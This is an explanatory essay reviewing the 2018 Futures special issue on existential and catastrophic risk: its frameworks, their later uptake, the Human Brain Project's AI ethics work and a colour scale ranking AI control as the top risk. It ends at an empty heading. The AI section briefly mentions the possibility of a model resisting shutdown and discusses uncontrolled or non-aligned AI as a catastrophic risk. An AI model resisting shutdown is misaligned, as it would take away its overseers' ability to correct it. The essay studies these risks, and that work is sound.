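# The 2018 Futures special issue on catastrophic and existential risk research

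## What the special issue was and what it said the field lacked

Researchers on existential and global catastrophic risk study events that could harm people across the whole planet, including human extinction. They study how such events might happen, how likely they are and what can be done about them. In September 2018 *Futures*, a journal of policy, planning and futures studies, published a special issue on the state of this research, "Futures of Research in Catastrophic and Existential Risk" (volume 102), with an editorial and fourteen papers. Adrian Currie, a philosopher then at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), edited the issue and wrote the editorial with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also of CSER. Most of the papers cover a single subject, such as chemical weapons, volcanoes or Korean cities, so the assessment of the field as a whole comes mainly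 from the five-page editorial and from two or three papers that propose general frameworks.

In *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) defined a global catastrophic risk as one that could cause serious harm on a planetary scale. An existential risk is a particularly severe kind that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of that life's potential for future development. A war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but it would be existential only if the survivors and their descendants could never rebuild.

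Neither definition is precise. The editors put no number on "serious harm", and proposed thresholds vary widely. In a later review, *Extinction of the human species*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) cited one proposal of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage and another of a tenth of the world's population, now about 800 million people. The weakness in the definition of existential risk is that somebody has to decide what humanity's "potential" is. Cremer and Kemp objected in *Democratising Risk* that a definition based on lost value ties the field to one group's values, and they wanted to separate the study of the risks from the ethics of extinction. Their objection does not affect the extinction half of the definition, because whether a species has died out does not depend on anybody's values. It is stronger against the half about potential. Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 wording is otherwise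 almost the same, but it makes the value judgement explicit by referring to potential for "desirable" development.

Ordinary research methods work badly on these risks. The events are very rare or have never happened, so researchers have little data. Many of the dangers also come from human activity or new technology, and they change while researchers study them. Disaster planners usually count on recovering, compensating the victims and building back better. Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Classifying global catastrophic risks* that this approach is inadequate where people have little time to react and "no second chance".

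Humanity's survival so far is not much comfort either. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh opened with the possibility that around 70,000 years ago the human population fell to between three and ten thousand, perhaps after a supervolcanic eruption. They acknowledged that the timing, the extent and the volcano's role are all disputed. Humans survived, but they did not have today's technologies, and regions did not depend on each other as they do now. The editors concluded that researchers do not know the probabilities of the known dangers and have not yet identified all the dangers.

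### How the issue came about

The editors traced organised research on these risks to 2003, when the astronomer Martin Rees published *Our Final Century?*. They also dated Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to that year, though it opened in 2005. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute followed in 2011, CSER and the Global Challenges Foundation in 2012, an institute for "global survivability" at Kyoto University in 2013, the Future of Life Institute in 2014 and a law and governance group in Freiburg in 2016. Governments had started to take notice. The British chief scientific adviser's report for 2014 had a chapter on existential risk, and the Finnish government sponsored a report on it in 2017. *Futures* had already published special issues on human extinction in 2009 and on confronting catastrophic threats in 2015 (Baum and Tonn, 2015).

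Many of the 2018 papers began as talks at the first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk, which CSER held at Clare College from 12 to 14 December 2016. The conference was subtitled "Managing Emerging Risks – Where Next?" (PreventionWeb, *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2016*, 2016). CRASSH (2016), Cambridge's research centre for the humanities and social sciences, announced one day on machine intelligence, one on biodiversity, climate and other environmental risks, and one on bioengineering. The announcement included a call for abstracts from graduate students and early-career and mid-career researchers.

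At least five of the papers trace back to talks at that meeting. CSER's *Videos from our 2016 Conference now online* (2017) records that Claire Craig and Jo Husbands gave keynote lectures on the subjects of their later papers. Avin and John Halstead presented their papers there. Peter Kareiva's talk on avoiding species extinction also grew into a paper. Micu (2018) covered it for the website ZME Science, in *Ignorance is more deadly than evil, despite what blockbusters show*, months before the volume appeared. Machine intelligence took up a third of the conference, but only one of the fourteen papers is mainly about AI.

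The Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for the conference and supported several of the papers. The Future of Life Institute, itself part of the field under review, gave the conference a smaller grant.

### The papers and their authors

CSER sorted the fourteen papers into four groups. "Global Catastrophic Risks Broadly" contains the three general papers. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, looked beyond external hazards, such as asteroids and pathogens, to the weaknesses in human societies that make those hazards more damaging. Avin and colleagues classified disaster scenarios by which system fails, how the failure spreads and why nobody prevented it. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Global catastrophic and existential risks communication scale*, proposed six colours, from white to purple, for telling policymakers how serious a risk is. The colour depends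 mainly on the probability of human extinction within a hundred years.

Five papers come under "Specific Risks and Interventions". Kareiva and Carranza (2018), in *Existential risk due to ecosystem collapse*, argued that the worst environmental danger is scientists' ignorance of how separate stresses on nature amplify one another. Denkenberger and Blair (2018), in *Interventions that may prevent or mollify supervolcanic eruptions*, listed 64 possible measures. Two papers concern geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Halstead (2018), in *Stratospheric aerosol injection research and existential risk*, asked whether scientists should study injecting cooling particles into the upper atmosphere, and found only a tentative case for doing so, starting with governance and security. Currie examined how rules for geoengineering research change the incentives of the scientists who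 do it. Donghyun Kim and Seul-Ki Song measured changes in the capacity of Korean cities to cope with climate change.

"Technology, Ethics and Governance" is the smallest group, with two papers. Husbands discussed "dual use" research in biology, useful work that somebody could use to cause harm, and wanted scientists to treat that danger as part of their general social responsibility. In *Accompanying technology development in the Human Brain Project*, Aicardi, Fothergill and colleagues (2018) considered how a large European neuroscience programme should handle the risks of AI.

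The remaining four papers are on "Law, Policy, Governance". *Preserving the norm against chemical weapons* (Crowley, Shang and Dando, 2018) described a campaign to strengthen the international ban as neuroscience makes new incapacitating drugs possible. In *The findings of an empirical study of the application of criminal law*, Binder (2018) counted criminal prosecutions after disasters and found 48 before 2000 and 152 from then to September 2016. Craig explained how the British government communicates extreme risks. *Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2018) proposed, among other things, a parliamentary group for people not yet born.

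Some of the material in the issue is only distantly related to extinction. Most of Binder's cases, for example, are structural failures and accidents at sea. The editors wanted this breadth because they hoped to connect the field with people who already knew about disasters, law and risk communication. As a result, much of the volume provides evidence about those neighbouring subjects and little about existential risk research itself.

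The fourteen papers have 32 authors. Seven of them, Currie and the six who wrote *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, were at CSER. This matches CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report*, which credits the centre's researchers with three of the fifteen pieces, the editorial included. At least sixteen of the other authors worked outside Cambridge. Liu, Lauta and Maas were in Copenhagen, Kareiva and Carranza at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Crowley, Shang and Dando at Bradford. Aicardi and colleagues were at King's College London, De Montfort University and Oxford. Turchin was at a foundation in Moscow, Denkenberger at Tennessee State University and two American non-profits, and Binder at Chapman University in California.

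Only seven of the issue's 32 authors were from CSER, but the centre also influenced it in other ways. It ran the conference and supplied the editor, and its researchers mentored the Cambridge students who set up the parliamentary group that Jones and colleagues had proposed.

### What the editors thought was missing

Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought researchers had done excellent work on "knock outs", their term for sudden single events such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, pandemics, physics experiments that go catastrophically wrong, and artificial superintelligence. They were less satisfied with the study of catastrophes that build up slowly or cascade as one failure sets off the next. Such risks are hard to work on because they cut across disciplines, and the editors suggested that they may therefore be understudied in the existential risk community.

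Those are two claims, and the evidence for them is uneven. The editors could support the claim that slow damage matters with research on mass extinctions, which suggests that an asteroid strike or large volcanic eruption causes a mass extinction only where ecological communities have already lost resilience. They concluded that researchers should study how shocks and subtler stresses affect the stability of whole systems, and should also consider smaller hazards.

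The editors based the claim of neglect on their own judgement and that of their contributors, not on a count of publications or funding. Avin and colleagues also wrote that earlier research had mainly traced the path from one catastrophic event to mass death, but Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the editors, co-wrote that paper, so it is hardly independent support. The agreement of Liu and colleagues in Copenhagen and of Kareiva and Carranza in Los Angeles is stronger support. The editors confined the charge to "this community". They acknowledged that separate groups of specialists on particular risks, disaster response and resilience already existed, and regretted, among other things, that existential risk researchers had such weak ties to them.

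The editorial makes six recommendations. The most direct is to study both sudden risks and slow or cascading ones, along with methods for predicting and reducing them. Because the field had almost no such methods of its own, the editors also recommended borrowing from other disciplines. They mentioned horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of change, and the Delphi technique, in which experts answer repeated rounds of questions and see one another's answers between rounds. They also spoke favorably of games, including one Avin had helped to design, a version of *Civilization V* that includes advanced AI.

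They also asked for more creative research, because unprecedented dangers may call for untested remedies. They cited the supervolcano paper as an example of examining such remedies systematically. In a separate paper, whose abstract CSER reprinted, Currie argued that contemporary science does not reward the right sort of creativity, so a successful science of existential risk would need different incentives. The editorial does not explain who should change those incentives or how.

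The call to move from study to intervention was the least original of the six. Baum and Tonn had complained in 2015 that scholars wrote mostly about the moral importance, probability and nature of the threats and too little about how to confront them. Three years later Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh were still asking for an "applied footing", with more understanding of how to deal with policymakers, technology leaders and the public. Craig's paper gave them one reason this is difficult. Politicians fear failing to act when they should, while scientists fear reporting a result that turns out not to be robust, so the two groups judge the same uncertain warning differently.

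Contributors to the special issue and its editors disagreed about near-term and long-term risks. Aicardi and colleagues wrote that speculation about general AI, meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks, was premature and drew attention away from the specialised systems already in use. The editors, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, accepted the warning about narrow focus but denied that attention to one kind of risk must come at the expense of another. They argued that work on today's technologies gets the right experts and a wider range of people involved early, which may help prevent later disasters. This is a sensible reason to think that the two kinds of work can support each other, but it does not quite answer the complaint about attention, because the few researchers and funders in a small field must still choose what to focus on.

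Their last and broadest recommendation was to make concern for the long term and for catastrophe a standard part of how societies develop technologies and institutions. They drew on Husbands's view of scientific responsibility and on the proposals of Jones and colleagues for Parliament. They admitted that it might be difficult to set strict bounds on the field, and suggested treating existential risk partly as a perspective from which to look at other subjects. That approach leaves the field without clear boundaries when it had barely formed. In March 2019, Häggström and Rhodes (2019) wrote in a *Guest Editorial* for another journal's special issue that the study of existential risk was not yet an established academic discipline.

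### Three kinds of uptake

None of the six recommendations has a deadline, a budget or a person responsible, and almost any later project on a slow-moving danger would fit at least one of them. Later work that matches what the editors asked for is therefore weak evidence that the special issue had an influence. Establishing influence would also require knowing who did the work and whether they knew of the special issue.

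The authors took some of the action themselves. The parliamentary group started work in January 2018, eight months before the date on the volume, and CSER announced it by saying "we recently mobilized". In 2024 Open Book Publishers reprinted at least three of the papers in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, where a note on the paper by Avin and colleagues describes their classification as a framework for much of CSER's research. These efforts show that the authors meant what they wrote, but not that they persuaded anyone else.

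The University of Copenhagen's research portal has listed 16 citations of the paper by Liu and colleagues, drawn from the Scopus database. Citations are some evidence of influence, but a citation may be just a mention in a list of related literature. A study that applies the paper's method is much better evidence.

Some later developments went the way the authors wanted but have no demonstrated connection to them. The United Nations General Assembly adopted a Pact for the Future in September 2024, and Morgan, Crichton and colleagues, in *Scoping Existing National Policy Recognition of Future Generations*, describe growing international attention to future generations in policy. Jones, O'Brien and Ryan had argued for the same cause in Britain six years earlier, but they had also surveyed existing arrangements in a range of other countries, so the trend was under way before they wrote.

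## Slow catastrophes, shared weaknesses and the call for broader research

Two of the special issue's general papers supported the editors' complaint that the field neglected slow and cascading disasters. Liu and colleagues argued that ordinary weaknesses in human societies could have the same outcome as an asteroid or a plague. Avin and colleagues looked for points where very different disasters do the same damage.

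### How a small shock could be enough

Liu and colleagues largely accepted the usual definition of an existential catastrophe but objected to the short list of ways researchers expected one to happen. Their argument starts from the logical point that a large enough hazard, such as a global nuclear war, might be sufficient to cause the catastrophe without being necessary for it.

Liu and colleagues then turned to history for other routes to catastrophe. Jared Diamond described the collapse of civilisations as slow and drawn out, while Niall Ferguson described civilisations that look stable until a slight disturbance brings them down. The two accounts fit together if weakness builds up slowly and the fall is quick. Past civilisations were largely separate, so each collapse stayed local. Because civilisations have since merged into one connected system, Liu and colleagues suggested that the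 weaknesses that once ruined a single society might now ruin all of them. If that is right, blocking the spectacular hazards one at a time may do little to reduce the overall danger. It could even make things worse if governments adopt a simple technical fix and put off harder reforms.

The logical point is sound, but the inference from history is weaker. Past collapses ended states and emptied cities, but people survived and built new societies. These cases are evidence that a small shock can topple a vulnerable society, not that one can wipe out a species or permanently prevent recovery. A global collapse would differ from past ones in leaving no intact neighbours to help with rebuilding. Still, Liu and colleagues did not estimate how likely such a collapse is or how often it would be permanent.

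They summed up their approach in a formula from disaster studies:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The formula works well for an earthquake. The hazard is the shaking, the vulnerability is buildings that cannot withstand it, and the exposure is their location in an earthquake zone. The multiplication signs mainly mean that if any one of the three is zero, so is the risk. An earthquake under an empty desert, for example, kills nobody. Governments cannot stop earthquakes, but they can change building codes and discourage people from settling on fault lines.

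Vacuum decay is a much harder case. In this hypothetical event, the basic physical state of the universe changes and the new state spreads outwards, altering the laws on which all chemistry depends. Everybody would be completely vulnerable and exposed, and no policy could change that, so only the probability of the hazard would matter. Liu and colleagues listed vacuum decay among humanity's vulnerabilities, but they also conceded that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter for a few enormous hazards, such as a physics experiment that makes this region of space uninhabitable.

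Liu and colleagues state in a note that the formula is "not a mathematically valid equation". They proposed no units and measured none of the terms, so nobody can use it to work out whether a sturdier food supply would reduce the risk more than a better search for asteroids. They used the formula to restate their main claim, but this adds no evidence for it. They moved the word "existential" from the hazard to the vulnerability or the exposure, so that an ordinary hazard multiplied by an existential vulnerability gives an existential risk.

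Their classification of vulnerabilities is more useful. It has four types, which differ in how the weakness arises.

| Type | Source of the weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | Being human, in this universe | Constant need for food, water and air |
| Passive | Failure to act | No programme for deflecting asteroids, as of 2018 |
| Active | Action without enough care | Reliance on the same few staple crops worldwide, which an engineered disease could destroy |
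| Intentional | Deliberate choice | Nuclear missiles ready to launch on a warning that may be false |

Law can do little about the need for air, but it has long dealt with omission, negligence and intention, which correspond to the other three types. Liu and colleagues hoped this would bring lawyers and political scientists into a field that technical experts and philosophers had dominated. They divided exposure similarly and gave New Orleans as an example of deliberate exposure. After Hurricane Katrina, the United States government spent billions rebuilding the city, knowing it would remain unsafe. People often have good reasons, such as history or livelihood, to accept a danger they could avoid.

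However, the categories overlap. Keeping missiles on alert is an intentional vulnerability, possessing them is an intentional exposure, and a nuclear war is a hazard, so anyone adding up the risks could count the same arsenal three times. The scheme is more useful as a checklist than as a way to sort risks into separate categories.

The checklist is also very long, and includes urbanisation, inequality, distrust of governments and perverse incentives in bureaucracies. Liu and colleagues were pleased that their approach could give everyday politics a place in the study of existential risk. But if almost any social weakness might contribute to extinction, researchers need a way to decide which matter most, and a formula whose terms have not been measured cannot provide one.

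Kareiva and Carranza applied similar reasoning to nature when they warned about scientists' ignorance. They were concerned with reinforcing feedbacks, in which one change causes others that amplify it. When sea ice melts, for example, the darker water beneath absorbs more sunlight, which warms the sea and melts more ice. Scientists who study each environmental stress separately can therefore underestimate what several will do together. Other feedbacks dampen change, so the danger is not necessarily large. But scientists know too little to put much confidence in a low estimate of it, which is a good reason for more research.

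Researchers have since moved toward a similar view of climate catastrophe. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field's publications and found an emerging consensus that such a catastrophe would probably come from several interacting stresses rather than one overwhelming impact.

### What different disasters have in common

Avin and colleagues classified disasters by the critical system that fails, the way the failure spreads and the failure to prevent it. A system is critical if disturbing it beyond some limit would sharply reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Their list runs from basic physical conditions, through the workings of cells and bodies, to food supply and health care. Spread needs separate study because a failed harvest in one region is not by itself a global catastrophe. Air and ocean currents,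 transport and digital networks can carry the damage further. Some threats, such as viruses and computer worms, also copy themselves.

Their best example is the loss of sunlight. An asteroid impact throws up dust, a supervolcanic eruption releases ash and gas, and a nuclear war sends up soot from burning cities. In each case the atmosphere carries the particles around the world, sunlight dims for years and harvests fail. Asteroid deflection and nuclear disarmament each address only one of these causes, but a way of producing food without sunlight would help after all three. Researchers who look at one scenario at a time may therefore undervalue alternative foods.

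Avin and colleagues noted that whether alternative foods are the best investment also depends on the probability of each disaster and on the cost and effectiveness of each remedy. They took the idea of alternative foods from a 2015 book by Denkenberger and Pearce. Their classification added a systematic way of finding remedies that work against several dangers.

Avin and colleagues applied their classification in two tables. One matched eight scenarios to the critical systems they threaten and the ways the damage spreads, and the other did the same for six remedies. They left failures of prevention out of both tables, explaining that adding these would split each scenario into many smaller ones. A pandemic that starts because a government spent too little on monitoring animal diseases calls for different policies from one that starts with a laboratory accident, but both appear in the first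 table simply as a pandemic.

This is a serious omission, because failures of prevention are the part of the problem that governments can change most directly. The paper discusses the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, where the authorities that supervised the nuclear industry also had the job of promoting it. The authors thought this conflict of interest contributed to the disaster. A completed table might have shown whether the same institutional fault recurs across other risks.

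Avin and colleagues wanted specialists in each system, spread mechanism and type of prevention to fill in the classification with short summaries that cited the evidence. Editors from several disciplines would combine the summaries in a central repository, and contributors would update it as knowledge advanced. Their models included the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, which commissions its entries from experts.

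In the 2019 paper on scientific creativity, Currie gave a more general reason for exploring unfamiliar ground. As Jehn and colleagues summarise it, scientific caution works only when researchers already have a rough idea of the solution, which they don't have for existential risk.

### Who took up the two frameworks

The closest match to the repository is CSER's "living bibliography" of existential risk research, which Shackelford and colleagues described in 2020. They combined crowdsourcing with machine learning to identify relevant publications. The bibliography is a list of papers, whereas Avin and colleagues had asked for expert summaries of the evidence. Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024) includes the description of the bibliography, but it is unclear whether anyone still maintains it. In July 2024, Jehn and colleagues collected the documents for their review from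 OpenAlex, a general catalogue of research, and used the bibliography's data only to check the overall trend.

A United Nations report looks at first like a larger success. In *Hazards with escalation potential*, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) set out to identify hazards that would cause global catastrophes "once paired with corresponding vulnerabilities and exposures". The International Science Council, one of the four bodies behind the report, says it names ten, including geological, biological, technological and social hazards. All can affect several systems at once and get past the usual responses.

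That closely resembles Liu and colleagues' thinking, but it is weak evidence that they influenced the United Nations. They had borrowed the terms hazard, vulnerability and exposure from disaster studies, where they were already common. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, which published the report, did not need to learn them from existential risk researchers. CSER was also one of the four bodies behind the report, and at least two of the report's seven authors, Lara Mani and Lalitha Sundaram, work there.

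There is a more direct link through the same two researchers, whom the UN office and the International Science Council commissioned to write a literature review to inform the report. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), the published review, explains both 2018 frameworks in detail. The frameworks may therefore have reached the UN through CSER. But the review was not published until May 2025, almost two years after the report, so it is unclear how much of this discussion was in the version used for the report.

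Sundaram and Mani also say that the framework of Liu and colleagues has been influential for "numerous authors". They cite two papers in support, both led by CSER researchers, including one led by Mani. The introductory note to the 2024 reprint of the paper by Liu and colleagues calls the approach "widely adopted" and points to two other chapters in the same anthology. The paper's citation count on Copenhagen's portal is too low to support such a broad claim.

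Mani's own 2021 study nevertheless applies the idea. Mani and colleagues identified places where important shipping lanes, submarine cables and other global systems lie close together near volcanoes, and argued that an eruption there could do worldwide damage without being supervolcanic. Liu and colleagues had this kind of danger in mind, a lesser hazard that meets a vulnerable and exposed system. The study also gives governments specific options, such as adding alternative routes.

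Sundaram and Mani describe a further framework, published by Arnscheidt and colleagues in 2025, that connects global catastrophic risk with research on complex systems. It keeps hazards and vulnerabilities and adds amplification and latent risk. Amplification is the growth of a disturbance as it passes through connected systems. Latent risk is danger that present actions create but that becomes active only if conditions change. For example, injecting particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet would create a latent risk, because temperatures could jump if the injections suddenly stopped.

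Amplification fills a gap in the 2018 formula, which does not explain how a small shock becomes a large one. The twelve authors included Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-edited the special issue, as well as Sundaram and Mani, so this was not an outside group discovering the issue. The two frameworks have been taken up most clearly in and around CSER, where one of them began.

### Whether the field became broader

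Jehn and colleagues provide the best figures on whether the wider field changed. They found 3,437 documents that mentioned "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" and grouped them by how many references they shared. After removing irrelevant and unconnected documents, they based their review on the remaining 1,105, in ten clusters. Annual output rose from about ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, although these counts include some false matches.

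The subject matter became more varied, but much of that change came before the special issue. Work on basic concepts and governance dominated from 2000 to 2010. Since then the research has been spread more evenly across subjects, in fairly stable proportions, and has diversified somewhat further in the last few years. The cluster on food security and resilience began in 2015. The special issue was itself varied, and the five of its papers that the review discusses each belong to a different cluster.

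AI remains the largest subject, at about a quarter of publications in most years, with climate change close behind. AI's real share may be higher, because much technical work on AI safety appears in online forums that academic catalogues do not cover. Nuclear war does not form a cluster of its own. Jehn and colleagues also found surprisingly little work on ecosystem collapse as a potential global catastrophe, seven years after Kareiva and Carranza wrote about it in the special issue.

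The search found only documents that use the field's own terms, which ecologists and nuclear specialists seldom use in their large literatures. These gaps therefore do not mean that nobody studies ecosystem collapse, but they suggest that existential risk researchers still have weak ties to the people who do, which was one of the editors' complaints in 2018.

The field's authors are less varied than its subjects. Sundaram and Mani searched Scopus for publications up to 2024 and found 455 on existential risk and 131 on global catastrophic risk. Authors in the United States and Britain accounted for 64.8 percent of the literature, compared with 3.4 percent for South America and 1.1 percent for Africa. Sundaram and Mani searched only for work in English, which probably exaggerates the imbalance. Jehn and colleagues, using a different catalogue, put the American and British share at around 60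 percent. They estimated from first names that about three-quarters of authors were men, and none of the ten most prolific was a woman.

Cremer and Kemp argued in 2021 that this narrowness affects the research itself. In *Democratising Risk* they criticised the field for relying on a single "techno-utopian" approach, which they considered flawed and risky. They wanted a wider range of methods and more public deliberation, and they also drew attention to the field's funding. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risk, though not all the AI grants concerned existential risk.

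A dispute about volcanoes illustrates the problem with methods. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a supervolcanic eruption this century at about 1 in 10,000. According to Sundaram and Mani, Cassidy and Mani put the risk of a civilisation-threatening eruption as high as 1 in 6 in a 2022 paper, and argued that low estimates like Ord's lead funders to neglect volcanoes. The two figures are compatible, because an eruption could threaten civilisation without causing an existential catastrophe. The gap between them depends on how well food supplies, trade and governments would cope, which Liu and colleagues wanted researchers to study.

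A defender of the older approach could reply that using a variety of methods does not guarantee accuracy. Public deliberation can help decide which risks a society should accept and whose interests count, but it cannot determine how much soot a nuclear war would produce or how long the soot would stay in the air. Narrow technical research is also the right place to start for hazards that could cause extinction by themselves, and Liu and colleagues said that such research remained necessary. This is a good argument against replacing technical work with deliberation, but a weaker one against adding other methods, because soot calculations cannot predict whether governments would share food or close their borders.

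## What the issue said about AI, and how it has held up

None of the fourteen papers is about technical alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The contributors who wrote about AI disagreed about it. Aicardi and colleagues thought speculation about general AI went further than the facts supported, while Turchin and Denkenberger ranked AI above every other danger on their scale. Liu and colleagues thought AI could bring about a catastrophe without becoming superintelligent, and Avin and colleagues listed weaponised AI as one of their eight scenarios.

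### Inside the Human Brain Project

Aicardi and colleagues worked in the Human Brain Project, a ten-year European Commission programme that began in 2013 and set out to build digital infrastructure for brain science and brain-inspired computing. They believed the project could contribute significantly to the development of AI, so they discussed how a research organisation should manage the risks. They covered both the nearer dangers of specialised systems and the existential risk from general AI, though they doubted that general AI was close.

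The project's size made this difficult. It had 112 partners in 24 countries, according to *Ethics Management and Responsible Research and Innovation in the Human Brain Project*, by Rainey, Stahl and colleagues. One of the project's thirteen subprojects dealt with ethics and society, and had separate teams for foresight, philosophical reflection, public engagement and ethics management. Rainey and Stahl also co-wrote the 2018 paper.

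The foresight team at King's College London tried to anticipate the social effects of the research. It studied the views of scientists and other interested groups, looked for early signs of new developments and wrote scenarios, some as short science fiction. The ethics managers had the more practical job of finding out what each group of scientists was doing and getting someone to deal with any problems. They sent out questionnaires on subjects from animal experiments to possible machine consciousness, and placed the issues on an "ethics map" by how likely they were to arise and how much they might affect society. They planned a response to each issue. Where no existing procedure fitted, they drafted a specific action plan and agreed it with the scientists concerned.

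Foresight was supposed to influence the research through these plans. Staff responsible for "researcher awareness" would turn the findings into draft plans, test them in workshops and pass them to the ethics rapporteurs, usually scientists, who were the contacts for their subprojects. If a plan exposed something the project had overlooked, the ethics managers could add it to their surveys, compliance checks and standard procedures.

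The foresight team's clearest success was its work on the misuse of neuroscience. It held workshops with scientists and engineers whose work might have political, security, intelligence or military uses, and together they wrote scenarios about problems such as the security of open-access supercomputers. These discussions contributed to a permanent, project-wide working group on dual use.

Elsewhere the connection was weaker. Rainey and colleagues said that anticipation, reflection and engagement were all taking place, but admitted that it was hard to make sure they led to action. The foresight team reached much the same conclusion after its work ended in 2020. In *Looking Back on the Human Brain Project's Foresight Lab 2013-2020*, Aicardi, Datta Burton and colleagues reported greater awareness among "some" researchers, but wanted ways to give foresight more "traction" on research priorities.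 They thought foresight researchers needed to be involved earlier and to have an accepted role with a project's governing bodies. Both accounts are insiders' assessments of their own work, so their admissions of difficulty are more persuasive than their claims of success. Neither gives an example of foresight about AI changing what the project's engineers built.

More surprisingly, Stahl, the Human Brain Project's ethics director, wrote in its *Ethics and Society in Brain Research* (2023) that the ethics of AI was among the topics "we did not have on the radar early on". Yet the foresight team had published a report on future computing and robotics in 2016, and the 2018 paper used machine intelligence as its main example. Stahl was looking back at an ethics map published in 2016, so he may have meant that AI was missing from the managers' list of issues even though their colleagues were already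 studying it. If so, the foresight work had again failed to reach the people who were supposed to act on it.

Stahl concluded that ethical issues change slowly, so a list of familiar ones can be used to predict most future ones. AI is an awkward case for that view because it was his own example of a topic the team had missed. He did allow that new technical capabilities could raise new concerns.

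The Human Brain Project later turned to AI. Its ethics and society group set out lessons from the wider debate in the project's *Opinion on Trust and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, and its foresight team studied trust between doctors and the developers of AI tools for health care. The team found that trust depended on openness about the data and the logic of the algorithms, and on involving doctors early. This research concerned specialised AI, which Aicardi and colleagues had said deserved more attention.

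Even a perfect version of this system would have had a limited effect on general AI. It could influence only the project's own researchers, and the most capable systems of 2026 came from companies training very large neural networks, not from efforts to simulate the brain.

### Was it premature?

In a passage that Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh quoted, Aicardi and colleagues called speculation about general AI, including suggestions that machine intelligence would soon overtake human intelligence, "somewhat premature". Their judgement about timing has held up poorly. As of December 2026, the leading general-purpose models can write software, do original mathematics and work for long periods on a computer with little supervision. They still make mistakes that a competent person would not, and people disagree about whether any of them matches humans across most intellectual tasks. But they are close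 enough that governments and companies now routinely discuss general AI.

Eight years is also not very long to prepare for such a technology. Researchers need time to find ways to control it and governments need time to pass laws, so people had good reason to start before anyone could say when it would arrive. Methods for aligning and monitoring AI are still imperfect in 2026, so it is hard to argue that work on them began too early.

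Aicardi and colleagues' position can be partly defended. Much of the speculation they objected to concerned a single machine that would rapidly improve itself and overtake humanity, which gave little guidance about chatbots or about models that millions of people use for different purposes. In 2018, one could reasonably have thought that such scenarios were too detailed for the evidence, but that would have justified speculating more carefully rather than waiting.

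The concern about specialised AI has held up much better. When the special issue appeared, the Dutch tax authority was already using a risk-scoring algorithm to select childcare benefit claims for checks. Officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. People could see that this was wrong and propose remedies, such as independent audits and a proper right of appeal, without a forecast about superintelligence. Present harms have identifiable victims, and governments can find out fairly quickly whether a remedy works. Both are good reasons to spend money on reducing these harms, even if a later catastrophe would be far worse.

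The editors replied that attention to different risks need not be "a zero-sum game". The spread of general-purpose models has strengthened that reply, because the same model can now help a student, screen job applicants and look for weaknesses in software. Rules on testing, transparency and responsibility developed for specialised systems are therefore relevant to general ones too. But some precautions against catastrophe, such as checking whether a model would resist being shut down, would not help a family wrongly accused of fraud.

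### Why AI was red

Turchin and Denkenberger took the idea of a colour scale from the Torino scale, which astronomers use to communicate the danger from asteroids. They matched each colour to a level of government action from an earlier classification by Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel.

| Colour | Chance of human extinction within 100 years | Example | Level of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Below 0.00001% | The Sun becoming a red giant | None |
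| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | An asteroid like the one associated with the extinction of the dinosaurs | Minor tax incentives |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | A supervolcanic eruption | Major programmes, such as a carbon tax |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | Full-scale nuclear war | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project |
| Red | 10–100% | The problem of controlling AI | Rationing, population control and strict regulation |
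| Purple | Imminent | A world war about to start | An economy organised around preventing extinction |

A second table seems to contradict this one. It sorts risks by probability and the size of the catastrophe, and it lists "non-aligned AI" at 1 to 10 percent over the century, assuming nobody does anything to prevent it. That would normally be orange, the rating Turchin and Denkenberger gave synthetic biology, which has the same probability range.

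The most likely explanation is severity, since the second table appears to place AI under the destruction of all life on Earth and synthetic biology under human extinction alone. Turchin and Denkenberger allowed users of the scale to adjust a colour for the size of the disaster. They thought a particle accelerator accident that destroyed the universe was improbable enough for white, but they moved it to green, partly because it could also kill any civilisations elsewhere. They had a similar worry about AI, which they thought might spread through the universe and prevent other civilisations from appearing.

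Timing may also have contributed to AI's red rating. They suggested raising the colour rating of dangers that might arrive within a few years, and perhaps within a few decades. They noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI research group in California, had recently raised its estimate of the chance of general AI around 2035. But they did not say which of these adjustments, if any, led them to rate AI red.

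They also allowed a colour to be used when nobody knows the probability, again with AI as the example. Experts' estimates of the danger ranged from "inevitable" to "impossible", so scientists might just agree to rate it red. A policymaker could infer from this that the scientists thought AI deserved more effort than volcanoes or asteroids, but not whether they thought a catastrophe was likely, or unlikely but exceptionally bad. Nobody can check a red rating for AI the way astronomers can check an asteroid's rating against its size and orbit.

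This problem matters in practice because the scale's colours are tied to government action. Turchin and Denkenberger defended their wide probability ranges by saying that governments would respond in nearly the same way to an asteroid with a 5 percent chance of hitting the Earth as to one with a 25 percent chance. But if the impact would cause extinction, their scale rates the first asteroid orange, which calls for a very large research project, and the second red, which calls for rationing. A minister choosing between those responses would be better served by separate statements of how likely the catastrophe is, how bad it would be and how confident the experts are.

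### The condition for purple

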